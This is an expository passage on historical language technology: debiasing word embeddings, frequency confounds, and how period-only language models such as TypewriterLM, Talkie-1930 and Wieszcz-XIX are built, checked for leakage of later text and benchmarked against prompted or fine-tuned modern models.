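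Their method has three main steps. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the main direction that the differences shared. Call this gender direction g, with length 1. They then removed it from every word that they thought should be neutral:

new vector = w − (w · g)g

They rescaled the result to length 1, then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender. The share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and the embeddings did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

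Debiasing word embeddings makes sense for a search engine. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine two students, John and Mary, whose web pages are nearly identical. If the embeddings put computing terms closer to men's names, a search for a computer scientist could rank John's page higher and make women in the field harder to find. They consider the objection that people should debias society instead, and reply that less biased software could help society a little and should at least not amplify its biases.

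For a historian, the same debiasing procedure would destroy the evidence. If "nurse" had a gender component of 0.5 in a corpus from 1900 and 0.2 in one from 2000, debiasing would set both to 0 and erase the change. Nelson's talk made this point by presenting the 2016 analogies as a way to reveal systems of power. Nelson and Einhorn's *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* describes the attraction of small embedding models: "The corpus was the perspective." Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that the original associations might be useful statistics in special cases, but recommended the debiased version wherever possible.

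### What else do embeddings measure?

Some evidence suggests that associations in embeddings reflect what people believe. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared publicly available embeddings with survey data and found that they matched closely on average. But an average match does not guarantee that a difference between two particular corpora reflects a difference in belief.

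In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets to compare 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They trained a baseline model on tweets from all the areas, then further trained a separate copy for each area on 500,000 local tweets. In each copy, they measured whether pleasant words were closer to names typical of white Americans than to names typical of Black Americans, and whether unpleasant words showed the reverse.

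When van Loon and colleagues accounted for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, the scores no longer had a statistically significant link with any of the five measures of racial hostility or segregation. Before this adjustment, areas with more anti-Black scores had more implicit bias in psychological tests, with a correlation of 0.23, but less racial resentment in surveys, with a correlation of −0.19. The adjustment shrank these associations to 0.06 and −0.05.

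The cause was word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group frequent words together and rare words together. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words even if nobody writes anything bad about the people who have it. Black names were rare in areas where few Black people lived, so the method showed apparent bias there.

This problem arose even though every area contributed the same number of tweets, so equal corpus sizes do not solve it. Resampling does not solve it either, because a name that is rare in the corpus will be about equally rare in every random sample, and all the samples will produce the same misleading score. Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for the frequency of the words being compared, or using embeddings designed not to depend on it. Word frequencies in real corpora seldom match as closely as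 in the invented example, where "liberty" and "law" were equally common in both corpora.

Van Loon and colleagues did not test Nelson's sums, but the sums may have the same weakness. "Caucasian" was probably much rarer than "negro" in her narratives, and that difference in frequency could account for some of the distance between the groups. Nelson and Einhorn refer readers to van Loon and colleagues for a critique of these simple vector operations and do not dispute it. They also accept that the early studies treated perspectives as fixed positions in a stable space.

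*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) offers a partial defence. It tested three sets of embeddings and found that ordinary, racially neutral words lay closer to European names than to African ones. Frequency explained less than 17% of the variation in the words' positions. But when the researchers replaced the common words with rare ones, the tilt towards European names remained strong in only one of the three sets. Frequency therefore doesn't fully explain the tilt, but its effect depends on the corpus, so researchers have to check it each time.

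These embeddings also give each word a single vector per corpus or period, however many senses the word has. In the newspapers that Soni and colleagues studied, "cabinet" shifted from meaning a place for storing antiquities to meaning a group of presidential advisers. The vectors show that the balance of uses changed, but someone still has to read the articles to find out what the writers meant. Embeddings cannot answer questions or continue sentences either, which is one reason researchers have started to train full language models on texts from a single period.

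## How is a language model built from the texts of one period only?

Researchers build a period-only language model by pretraining it from scratch on texts from before a fixed date, its cutoff. They don't start from a modern model because it has already been trained on accounts of later events. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. A model with a 1913 cutoff avoids this problem, provided that no later text gets into its training data. Leakage is the entry of later facts or language into that data, and preventing it takes up much of the researchers' work.

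*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of building TypewriterLM, an English model. The researchers released both the corpus and the model, and traced some of their own leaks.

### Collecting and cleaning old text

The TypewriterLM corpus has about 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, the last year before the First World War. Most of it is from the nineteenth century, and almost 98% comes from Harvard Library's digitised books, so the model mostly reflects what that library kept. For variety, the team added British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, but the trials supply only about one token in 1,400. The corpus covers more than two centuries, so Klein's objection to MacBERTh's long time span also applies, in a milder form.

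All of this text began on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text, often misreads old type or runs two columns together. Luo and colleagues kept a Harvard book only if its OCR quality scores were above 92. They also removed paragraphs shorter than 100 characters and rejoined words split across lines.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured the effect of OCR errors while building Talkie-1930, a larger period-only model. For the same amount of computing, training on ordinary OCR text gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer recognition systems make fewer mistakes, but the team found that they tend to insert modern facts into transcriptions of old pages.

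Old books also pick up newer text. Libraries stamp them and record who donated them, and later editors add notes. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits.

### Training the model

The team then trained a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Training starts from single bytes (a plain English letter is one byte) and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until there are 32,000 tokens. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and then "th" and "e" might become "the". A tokenizer from a modern model would have included tokens for words common on today's web, such as "website".

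TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained it on about 140 billion tokens, which meant going over the corpus about 2.6 times:

54 billion × 2.59 ≈ 140 billion

The number of books written before 1913 is fixed, whereas developers who work with web text can often collect new pages instead of repeating old ones.

### Answering questions in period words

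After pretraining, a model can only continue text. If a user types a question, the model may well produce more questions, because in many books one question follows another. Developers therefore fine-tune it on instructions paired with suitable responses. People today or modern language models usually write these pairs, and either would bring back the language that the cutoff was meant to exclude. Even if developers deleted the anachronistic facts, a modern writer's vocabulary and idea of a good answer would remain.

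Luo and colleagues limit this problem with a rule that they call lexical grounding. Each response comes from a passage p, written before 1913, and every word in the response must belong to the set

V(p) ∪ A

Here V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. A program discards every response that breaks the rule, unless a small repair, such as mending a hyphenated word, fixes it.

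Suppose the passage is "The physician applied a poultice to the wound." The response "The physician applied a poultice" passes. "The doctor applied a dressing" fails because "doctor" and "dressing" aren't in the passage, although people used both words in 1913. The rule is stricter than the cutoff requires, but it is easy to enforce because the program doesn't need to know when any word entered the language. The program can't detect a modern arrangement of old words.

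The team built two sets of examples this way. For the smaller one, a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote questions to fit 1,000 grounded answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. The team added 30 longer conversations, half of them from parliamentary debates, with the speakers' exact words as the answers. For the larger set, they trained TypewriterLM itself to write a question for a given answer. A modern AI judge then filtered the results, leaving 287,860 usable pairs. Modern models therefore influenced the questions and the selection much more than the wording of the answers.

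Lexical grounding may have made the answers somewhat worse. Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a period-only model whose maker fine-tuned it on responses that modern models had written freely. On 376 prompts that needed no knowledge from after 1913, an AI judge preferred TypewriterLM's answer 46.5% of the time with the smaller set of examples and 42.0% with the larger. The team considers this competitive, though TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so one might have expected it to win. However, the judge was a modern model and may have preferred modern-sounding answers.

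### Does the cutoff hold?

One way to test a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. Researchers call this surprise and measure it in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Here p(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and each extra bit means half the probability. Dividing by the number of bytes makes texts of different lengths, and models with different tokenizers, comparable. Perplexity, a closely related measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is usually calculated per token, so it depends on the tokenizer.

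Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how surprising each description, together with its year, was to a language model. TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. For a description of 100 bytes, the difference is about 37 bits, which means the model assigns the later description a probability about 130 billion times lower. Llama 3.1, a modern model of similar size, showed no such rise over the decades.

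The rise is good evidence that most of the corpus is old. But part of the rise probably comes from wording, since descriptions of recent events use words that didn't exist in 1913. A few leaks can also go unnoticed in an average, so the team asked the models directly what each event was and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern model could identify and whose descriptions didn't mention a year.

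When an answer had to include the right year and another detail, TypewriterLM with the larger set of examples correctly answered 6.2% of the questions about events before its cutoff and 0.1% (about one in 1,168) of those about later events. When the team accepted any correct detail beyond the description, the figures rose to 20.3% and 0.6%.

The low figures for later events are only limited evidence that the training data was free of later text. TypewriterLM failed on most events from its own period, even though many of its books must have discussed them, so it would probably also fail on most events that appeared on only a few leaked pages.

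Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and the corpus contained a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. In the Harvard data, a serial's date can be the year of its first volume, so much later volumes passed the filter. The team warns that leaked social values would be even harder to find than leaked facts.

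### How capable is it?

Luo and colleagues also gave several models standard multiple-choice tests. ARC consists of school science questions, split into an easy and a hard set. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | ARC, easy (%) | ARC, hard (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
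|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

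TypewriterLM beats the smaller period-only models, but it scores below GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019 with about a fifth as many parameters, on all three tests. The gap on the hard science questions is not statistically significant. Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. The team took 2,048 HellaSwag scenes about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, so most of the gap between these two models on HellaSwag seems to come from the style of the English. Style can't explain the lead of Qwen3-4B, whose score also fell but was still much higher at 54.0%.

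### Talkie-1930 and Ranke-4B

Levine and colleagues had far more text for Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions as well as books. They chose this cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

To prevent leakage, Talkie's developers built a classifier that looks for anachronistic sequences of words and used it to filter out whole documents, but it missed some. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters could give the year Franklin Roosevelt became president (1933) and the names of some of his New Deal laws, and the final version can give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, noted that anyone could download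 the model but that the team had not released its training data. Without the data, outsiders can't trace a leak to a particular volume the way Luo and colleagues did.

Talkie's later training relied more on modern AI. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. Next, they had Talkie respond to varied new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the responses, and adjusted Talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

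This later training made Talkie much more useful. In the event test by Luo and colleagues, it raised the share of fully correct answers about events before Talkie's cutoff from 2.9% to 34.5%. But it also introduced modern habits, and the 7-billion-parameter version began answering in the style of an internet list article. Levine and colleagues accept that using an AI judge inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use period-only models as judges in future.

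Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models from the universities of Zurich and Cologne. Luo and colleagues report that its makers trained the models on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich and colleagues say that they pretrain and fine-tune each model only on texts from before its cutoff.

In an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), a reader worried about wrongly dated books, and Göttlich explained the team's precautions. They drop documents whose date is uncertain in the source, and if there are several possible dates, they use the latest. During training, they check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after it. Using the latest date would exclude a serial catalogued as "1882–1931", but not if the catalogue gave only 1882.

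A family of models is closer to Underwood's proposal than a single model, because researchers can compare models that differ mainly in their cutoff dates. However, the training data for a model of everything up to 1946 also includes the text from before 1913. If a belief changed between the two dates, the later model would partly average the old view with the new one, and the difference between the models would understate the change.

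### Polish: enough text, but hard to read

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) single-handedly built a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The existing hand-annotated corpus for the period has about a million words. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a million words would support only about a hundred thousand parameters. Kocur's largest model has 349 million parameters, with about 19 different training tokens per parameter. By the same rule, TypewriterLM is much larger than the model of about 2.7 billion parameters that its corpus would suit on a single pass.

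Most of the Polish documents are issues of newspapers and magazines, and almost four fifths of the text comes from one digital library in Kraków. Kocur drew 20 short passages at random from 12 documents and tried to correct them by hand. Eleven were easy to repair, with errors in 0.68% of characters. The other nine, or 45%, were beyond repair, mostly because the software had mixed up columns or articles. Twenty passages are too few for a precise rate, but the result shows that counting misspelled words isn't enough, because the sentences on a page can make no sense even when every word is correct.

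Finding later text by its vocabulary was also difficult because older texts can contain names and dates that look later. "Stalin" turned up as a surname in the press of 1914, and the encyclopaedia date "1989" was a misreading of 1289. A 1908 report of a loan mentioned 1968, when the last payment would be due. Kocur therefore removed some words from the list of warning signs and counted others only when several signs appeared together. Even with these changes, the filter removed 2.5% of the text, and the number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

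After the model was trained, Kocur found 90 texts in the corpus that were written after the period. Most were modern translations of older works, which the library had filed under the period of the original. Later texts make up 0.04% of the corpus, or 0.38% if every doubtful case is counted.

Kocur tested the cutoff by putting 14 period terms and 14 later ones into sentences in an old-fashioned style. The 349-million-parameter model averaged 0.89 bits per byte on the period terms and 3.95 on the later ones. Bielik, a modern Polish model more than four times as large, averaged 1.39 and 1.26. This is strong evidence that the cutoff worked, because a model that was simply worse than Bielik would have done worse on both sets. The filter had used some of the later terms to exclude documents, but a new set that included "radar", "penicillin" and "nylon" gave almost the same result.

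When asked about later events, the model answered with something from its own period. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the EU as a union of royal houses.

Training this model and two smaller ones cost about $104 in rented computing, so cost need not prevent researchers from building several small models. Kocur also found that, at these sizes, a second pass through the corpus improved predictions only about half as much as moving to the next larger model. Repetition therefore still helps when text is scarce.

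### Classical Chinese: books without dates

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese writing from before 1840, around the start of the First Opium War. The open collections of classical Chinese give a title and at best a dynasty, whereas English library books usually come with a year of publication. Many of the files in these collections are also twentieth-century editions with modern notes mixed into the old text.

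The first attempt failed. Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, but this rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644 but included twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the model continued with the next, which began in 1851.

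For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify 9,643 books as earlier or later than 1840, using their titles, categories and the first characters of their text. The modern model supplied only labels, so none of its own writing entered the corpus. Liu then deleted paragraphs that contained later reign names, Western-style years or modern scholars' names. The final corpus had 12,262 books and about 1.28 billion characters, and Liu used it to train a model with 983 million parameters.

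Liu then looked for other signs of later text, because searching for the same names again would only have shown that the deletion had worked. Liu found at least four books that were probably too late, prefaces from 1914 and 1921, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

To test the model, Liu used a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. For each period, Liu divided the model's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, to allow for some passages being harder than others. The result was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840:

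1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38

For four modern models, the same ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. But other models of old Chinese text also scored above 1, including the failed first version, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a model's cutoff is 1840.

Liu then ran a more informative experiment with two smaller models of identical design. One was trained on the corpus up to 1840, and the other on the same corpus plus court records and books from later years, which added only 2.7% to the text. With the added text, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models gave similar results for every decade up to the 1810s and began to differ in the 1820s, where the additional records start. Surprise therefore depends on whether a model's corpus covers the events.

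Lüshi-1840's coverage of events ends closer to 1820 than to 1840, the date in its name. Officials compiled the court records for 1821–1850 only in 1856, so a corpus of texts written before 1840 has little about the preceding 20 years. The same gap could occur in any language where the main accounts of events come out years later, although newspapers would shorten the delay.

The search of the corpus found later material that none of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed, so testing a model cannot replace checking the texts it was trained on.

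### Forecasts and discoveries

Economists want models trained only on texts from before a given date, because a forecast is worthless if the training data already contains the outcome. In an example from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a modern model was asked to rank healthcare shares as if it were 1 December 2019, before any public news of Covid-19, but its reasons included the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine. When asked to correct itself, it removed the three most obvious references to later events but left other later information in. Luo and colleagues report that finance researchers have already trained families of models with a cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024.

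For earlier periods, Göttlich and colleagues propose forecasting elections and reconstructing what people believed was possible. Results are preliminary. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature were to Talkie. Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that events soon after the cutoff are easier to predict than those several decades later, but it doesn't show whether Talkie could have forecast any of them.

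Another proposal is to test whether a model can make a discovery that came after its cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *GPT-1905*, a sister model of GPT-1900, has a cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity and light. Such a test would need an exceptionally clean corpus, since a single physics textbook from after the cutoff could reveal the answer.

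So far, the results are more modest. Levine and colleagues showed Talkie some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it turned a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

### Can these models stand in for people of the past?

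In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed that behavioural scientists use models of historical text as simulated participants, in place of people who are no longer alive. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for historical models, quotes their hope of reproducing the "collective mentality" of the writers. It also raises the objection that a model of texts may not model the minds of the people who wrote them. People who wrote for publication were a small and unusual group, and they didn't write down everything they thought.

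Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, studied how living people respond to a period-only model. Most people think that others were kinder and more honest in the past, although surveys over the decades show little change. Psychologists call this the illusion of moral decline. The team randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to use either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model.

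Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then chatted with their model and tried to predict how it would complete sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband could support her. Afterwards they repeated the ratings.

Before the experiment, the Talkie group rated people today 0.80 points lower than people 100 years ago, and afterwards 0.07 points higher. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap hardly changed, from −0.61 to −0.54. The difference between the two changes was 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.15. It came almost entirely from lower ratings of people 100 years ago, since ratings of people today stayed about the same.

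Random assignment shows that the experience with Talkie caused the change, but not which part of the experience did. Participants knew they were using a historical model, and Talkie also differs from GPT-5.5 in size and style. A better comparison would use the model that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text with the same design and amount of computing as Talkie. The choice of topics probably mattered too. The 12 possible questions included ones about interracial marriage and same-sex relations, and the two models gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12. Questions about honesty in business might have produced a smaller effect. Yakura and colleagues also measured the change only minutes after the conversation, so it may not have lasted.

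They list four things that anyone running such an experiment should establish:

- what material the model's picture of the period rests on;
- whether the cutoff holds for the whole system that participants use, including any added instructions or filters;
- how the researchers chose the answers that participants saw;
- what else differs between the historical model and the one used for comparison.

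The first of these matters most for Varnum's proposal, because a simulated participant is useful only if its answers resemble those of real people. Yakura and colleagues checked this on a small scale. Eight of their questions came from Gallup polls, and Talkie took the same side as the public on five. Random guessing would have matched four on average. The earliest of these polls dates from 1936 and Talkie's cutoff is 1930, so some of the mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after the cutoff.

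## Can prompting or fine-tuning a general model do the same job?

Pretraining a period-only model takes a lot of clean old text, and the result is usually less capable than a modern model. It would be much easier to start from a general model, already trained on text from many periods, and get it to write like someone from the past. A researcher could prompt it with a date and a few examples, or fine-tune it on a few hundred passages. If this worked, the variety of models that Underwood asked for would cost very little to build. But the model could still write anachronisms, because neither method deletes what it learned about later times.

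In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested both methods to find out whether language models could support experiments that can't be run on the past itself. For instance, the New Woman novel, fiction from around 1900 about women who wanted more independence, may have changed what people thought about marriage. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune one model with these novels and another without them, then ask both about marriage. The comparison would mean little if the models answered like people today.

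### A test with models from 2024

Underwood and colleagues took passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and had three models continue them:

- GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, received a prompt with the book's date, an instruction to keep the same style, and either one or twenty examples of period prose.
- GPT-4o-mini, a smaller general model, first went through fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages and their continuations from other books of the same decade.
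- GPT-1914 was a period-only model with 774 million parameters, pretrained on 26.5 billion tokens from books of 1880 to 1914.

People are not very good at dating short passages, so the team trained a separate program to do it. They then compared the dates it gave to each model's writing with the dates it gave to authentic passages. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

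KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x) / M(x)]

P is the distribution of dates for the authentic passages, Q is the distribution for the model's passages, and M is the average of the two. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the program dates 80% of authentic passages before 1950 but only 20% of a model's passages. If we group the dates into just two periods, before 1950 and from 1950 on, the divergence is about 0.28. If the shares were 50% and 45%, it would be about 0.002.

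Prompting failed this test. GPT-4o had a divergence of 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples didn't help. The divergence was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

One passage, from 1913, stopped just before a discussion of "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and then moved on to wildlife photography. GPT-1914 used vocabulary that suited the period, such as gelatine plates and paper coated with collodion, a chemical that early photographers used, but its advice made little sense.

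### What experts could still see

The dating program probably relied on rough features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also asked human experts. They chose 250 passages on topics that people understood differently a century ago. One was an encyclopaedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another was on beri-beri, which doctors often blamed on a fungus before they recognised it as a dietary deficiency. The team wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on a different four fifths of the questions and answers. Each copy then answered the questions it hadn't been trained on.

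Three experts each read 120 answers and decided whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have written them. They accepted 48.3% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64.2% from GPT-4o and 80.0% from the fine-tuned copies. It is hard to say how good 80% is, because nobody rated the authentic passages in the same way. The experts also found the task difficult. They agreed on 79.4% of answers, but "plausible" was twice as common as "not plausible", so people guessing in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time:

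(2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.56

Many answers required research, and others came down to questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

The team then tried a different test, showing new experts four unlabelled answers to the same question and asking them to pick the one authentic answer. The experts picked it 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned model's answers had been indistinguishable from a period writer's, the experts would have picked the two about equally often. Instead, they chose the authentic answer in 83 of the 128 cases where they picked one or the other, or about 65%.

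Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of the past might require pretraining on period text. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages cost them $29.50, whereas the computing for GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates. However, they did not include GPT-1914 in the tests with human experts, who would probably have recognized its output by its weak reasoning. The case for pretraining therefore depended mostly on the shortcomings of the cheaper methods.

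### Does fine-tuning remove later knowledge?

A fine-tuned model can sound old and still draw on modern knowledge. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They divided English books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods and took 10 million tokens from each. For each period, they pretrained a 345-million-parameter model from scratch and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3, a modern 8-billion-parameter model, on the same text.

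They tested the models with sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which records when each sense of a word first appeared. The models had to supply a sentence's missing word, and the team counted an answer as correct if the right word was among a model's 100 most likely choices. Their measure of leakage was

leakage = share of later word senses that the model completes correctly

A more capable model can sometimes guess a later sense from context, so they also divided this figure by the share of earlier senses that the same model completed. For example, a model that completes 30% of the later senses and 60% of the earlier ones has a corrected leakage of 0.5.

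The fine-tuned models leaked more even after this correction. In one sentence, police were towing a car to a "pound", a sense that the dictionary dates to 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while the model pretrained on the same text didn't rank it in the top 100. The pretrained model did rank "silver" about twelfth after "three gold and a", although the dictionary dates "silver" as short for "silver medal" to 1960. This is weak evidence of leakage, because gold and silver often occur together in text from any period.

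The pretrained models also showed a change over time that barely appeared in the fine-tuned ones. An 1837 sentence describes a disease of pigs that people called "cholera". The pretrained model for 1750–1820 ranked the word about twelfth. Its rank rose and fell in the models for later periods, and it was outside the top 100 in the model for 1910–1940. Fittschen and colleagues connect this to the history of medicine, since "cholera" once covered many stomach illnesses in people and animals and only later came to mean one human disease. All five fine-tuned models ranked the word between 11th and 19th.

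These pretrained models are less fluent than the fine-tuned ones. They answered 70% to 74% of a set of grammar questions correctly, while the fine-tuned models reached 84%. But each took only about four and a half hours to train on a single chip, while fine-tuning the much larger Llama took about eight. They are suitable for comparing how people used words, but they would be poor at conversation because their training corpus was less than a five-thousandth the size of TypewriterLM's.

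MonadGPT is a historical chatbot made by fine-tuning a modern model. Liu doesn't consider it to have any cutoff, because fine-tuning leaves later knowledge in place.

How much anachronism matters depends on the task. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested six families of prompted models on Central European sources about past weather, mostly in German. The models rated the weather on a seven-point scale and tended to overestimate how warm it had been. The pattern was statistically significant, but the trend across centuries explained only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors. Anachronism therefore affected the ratings but wasn't the main source of error.

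### A larger test in 2026

General models have improved a great deal since the 2025 study. Underwood, Nelson, Wilkens and four colleagues tested newer ones with *Chronologic*, their September 2026 benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The team first drew books at random from Harvard's digitised collection, excluding famous authors whom the web often quotes. They then added less typical perspectives, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English books published in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo.

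Commercial models might have seen these texts in training. To check, the team removed 60 obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to fill them in. None of the 240 attempts succeeded, so memorised text is unlikely to explain much of the results.

Every question comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering. One asks how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India, from the perspective of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu's answer is that Indians introduced Western education themselves, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic and suit the broad period, so a model has to capture the perspective as well as the date.

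The questions fall into three groups. In 359, the model fills a gap in a passage, and in 273 it writes something new, such as a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The other 234 test knowledge and reasoning, and the model should decline to answer 62 of them. For example, one asks about the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook, written before the antenna was invented.

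### Which model finds the right answer most likely?

Likelihood scoring compares the per-token probability a model gives the authentic answer with those it gives wrong answers. The table shows how often each of four models gave the authentic answer the highest probability. It also shows their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct result. Lower Brier scores are better.

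| Model | Filling gaps (%) | Writing (%) | Knowledge and reasoning (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 0.1574 |
| Talkie's twin, trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 0.1628 |

The pretrained version of Talkie-1930 scored highest of all the models the team tested this way. Its lead over its twin, which matches it in design and computing, comes from its training text. This is direct evidence that pretraining on text from a chosen period improves a model's picture of that period.

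The team also fine-tuned Qwen, a Chinese general model, on 119 books from 1875 to 1924. Its gap-filling score rose by 27.6 points, to just below Talkie's, but its writing score rose by only 5.4 points and its knowledge score fell slightly.

Some of these differences come from style. Modern models wrote many of the wrong answers, and another modern model can assign their prose a higher probability than an authentic passage. This is why the ordinary Qwen could do worse than random guessing. A model can therefore gain points by favouring old-fashioned English, without capturing the perspective in the question. The team also included wrong answers from other historical texts, which makes this shortcut less useful.

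### Which model writes the best answer?

In free generation, a model writes its own answer and one of Anthropic's Claude models judges it. For 520 of the simpler questions, the judge compares the model's answer with the authentic one, without labels. The model passes if the judge rates its answer at least as good.

The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, receive partial credit. The judge compares the model's answer with several authentic and wrong answers, two at a time. The team then uses the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, to give each answer a strength θ:

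P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a))

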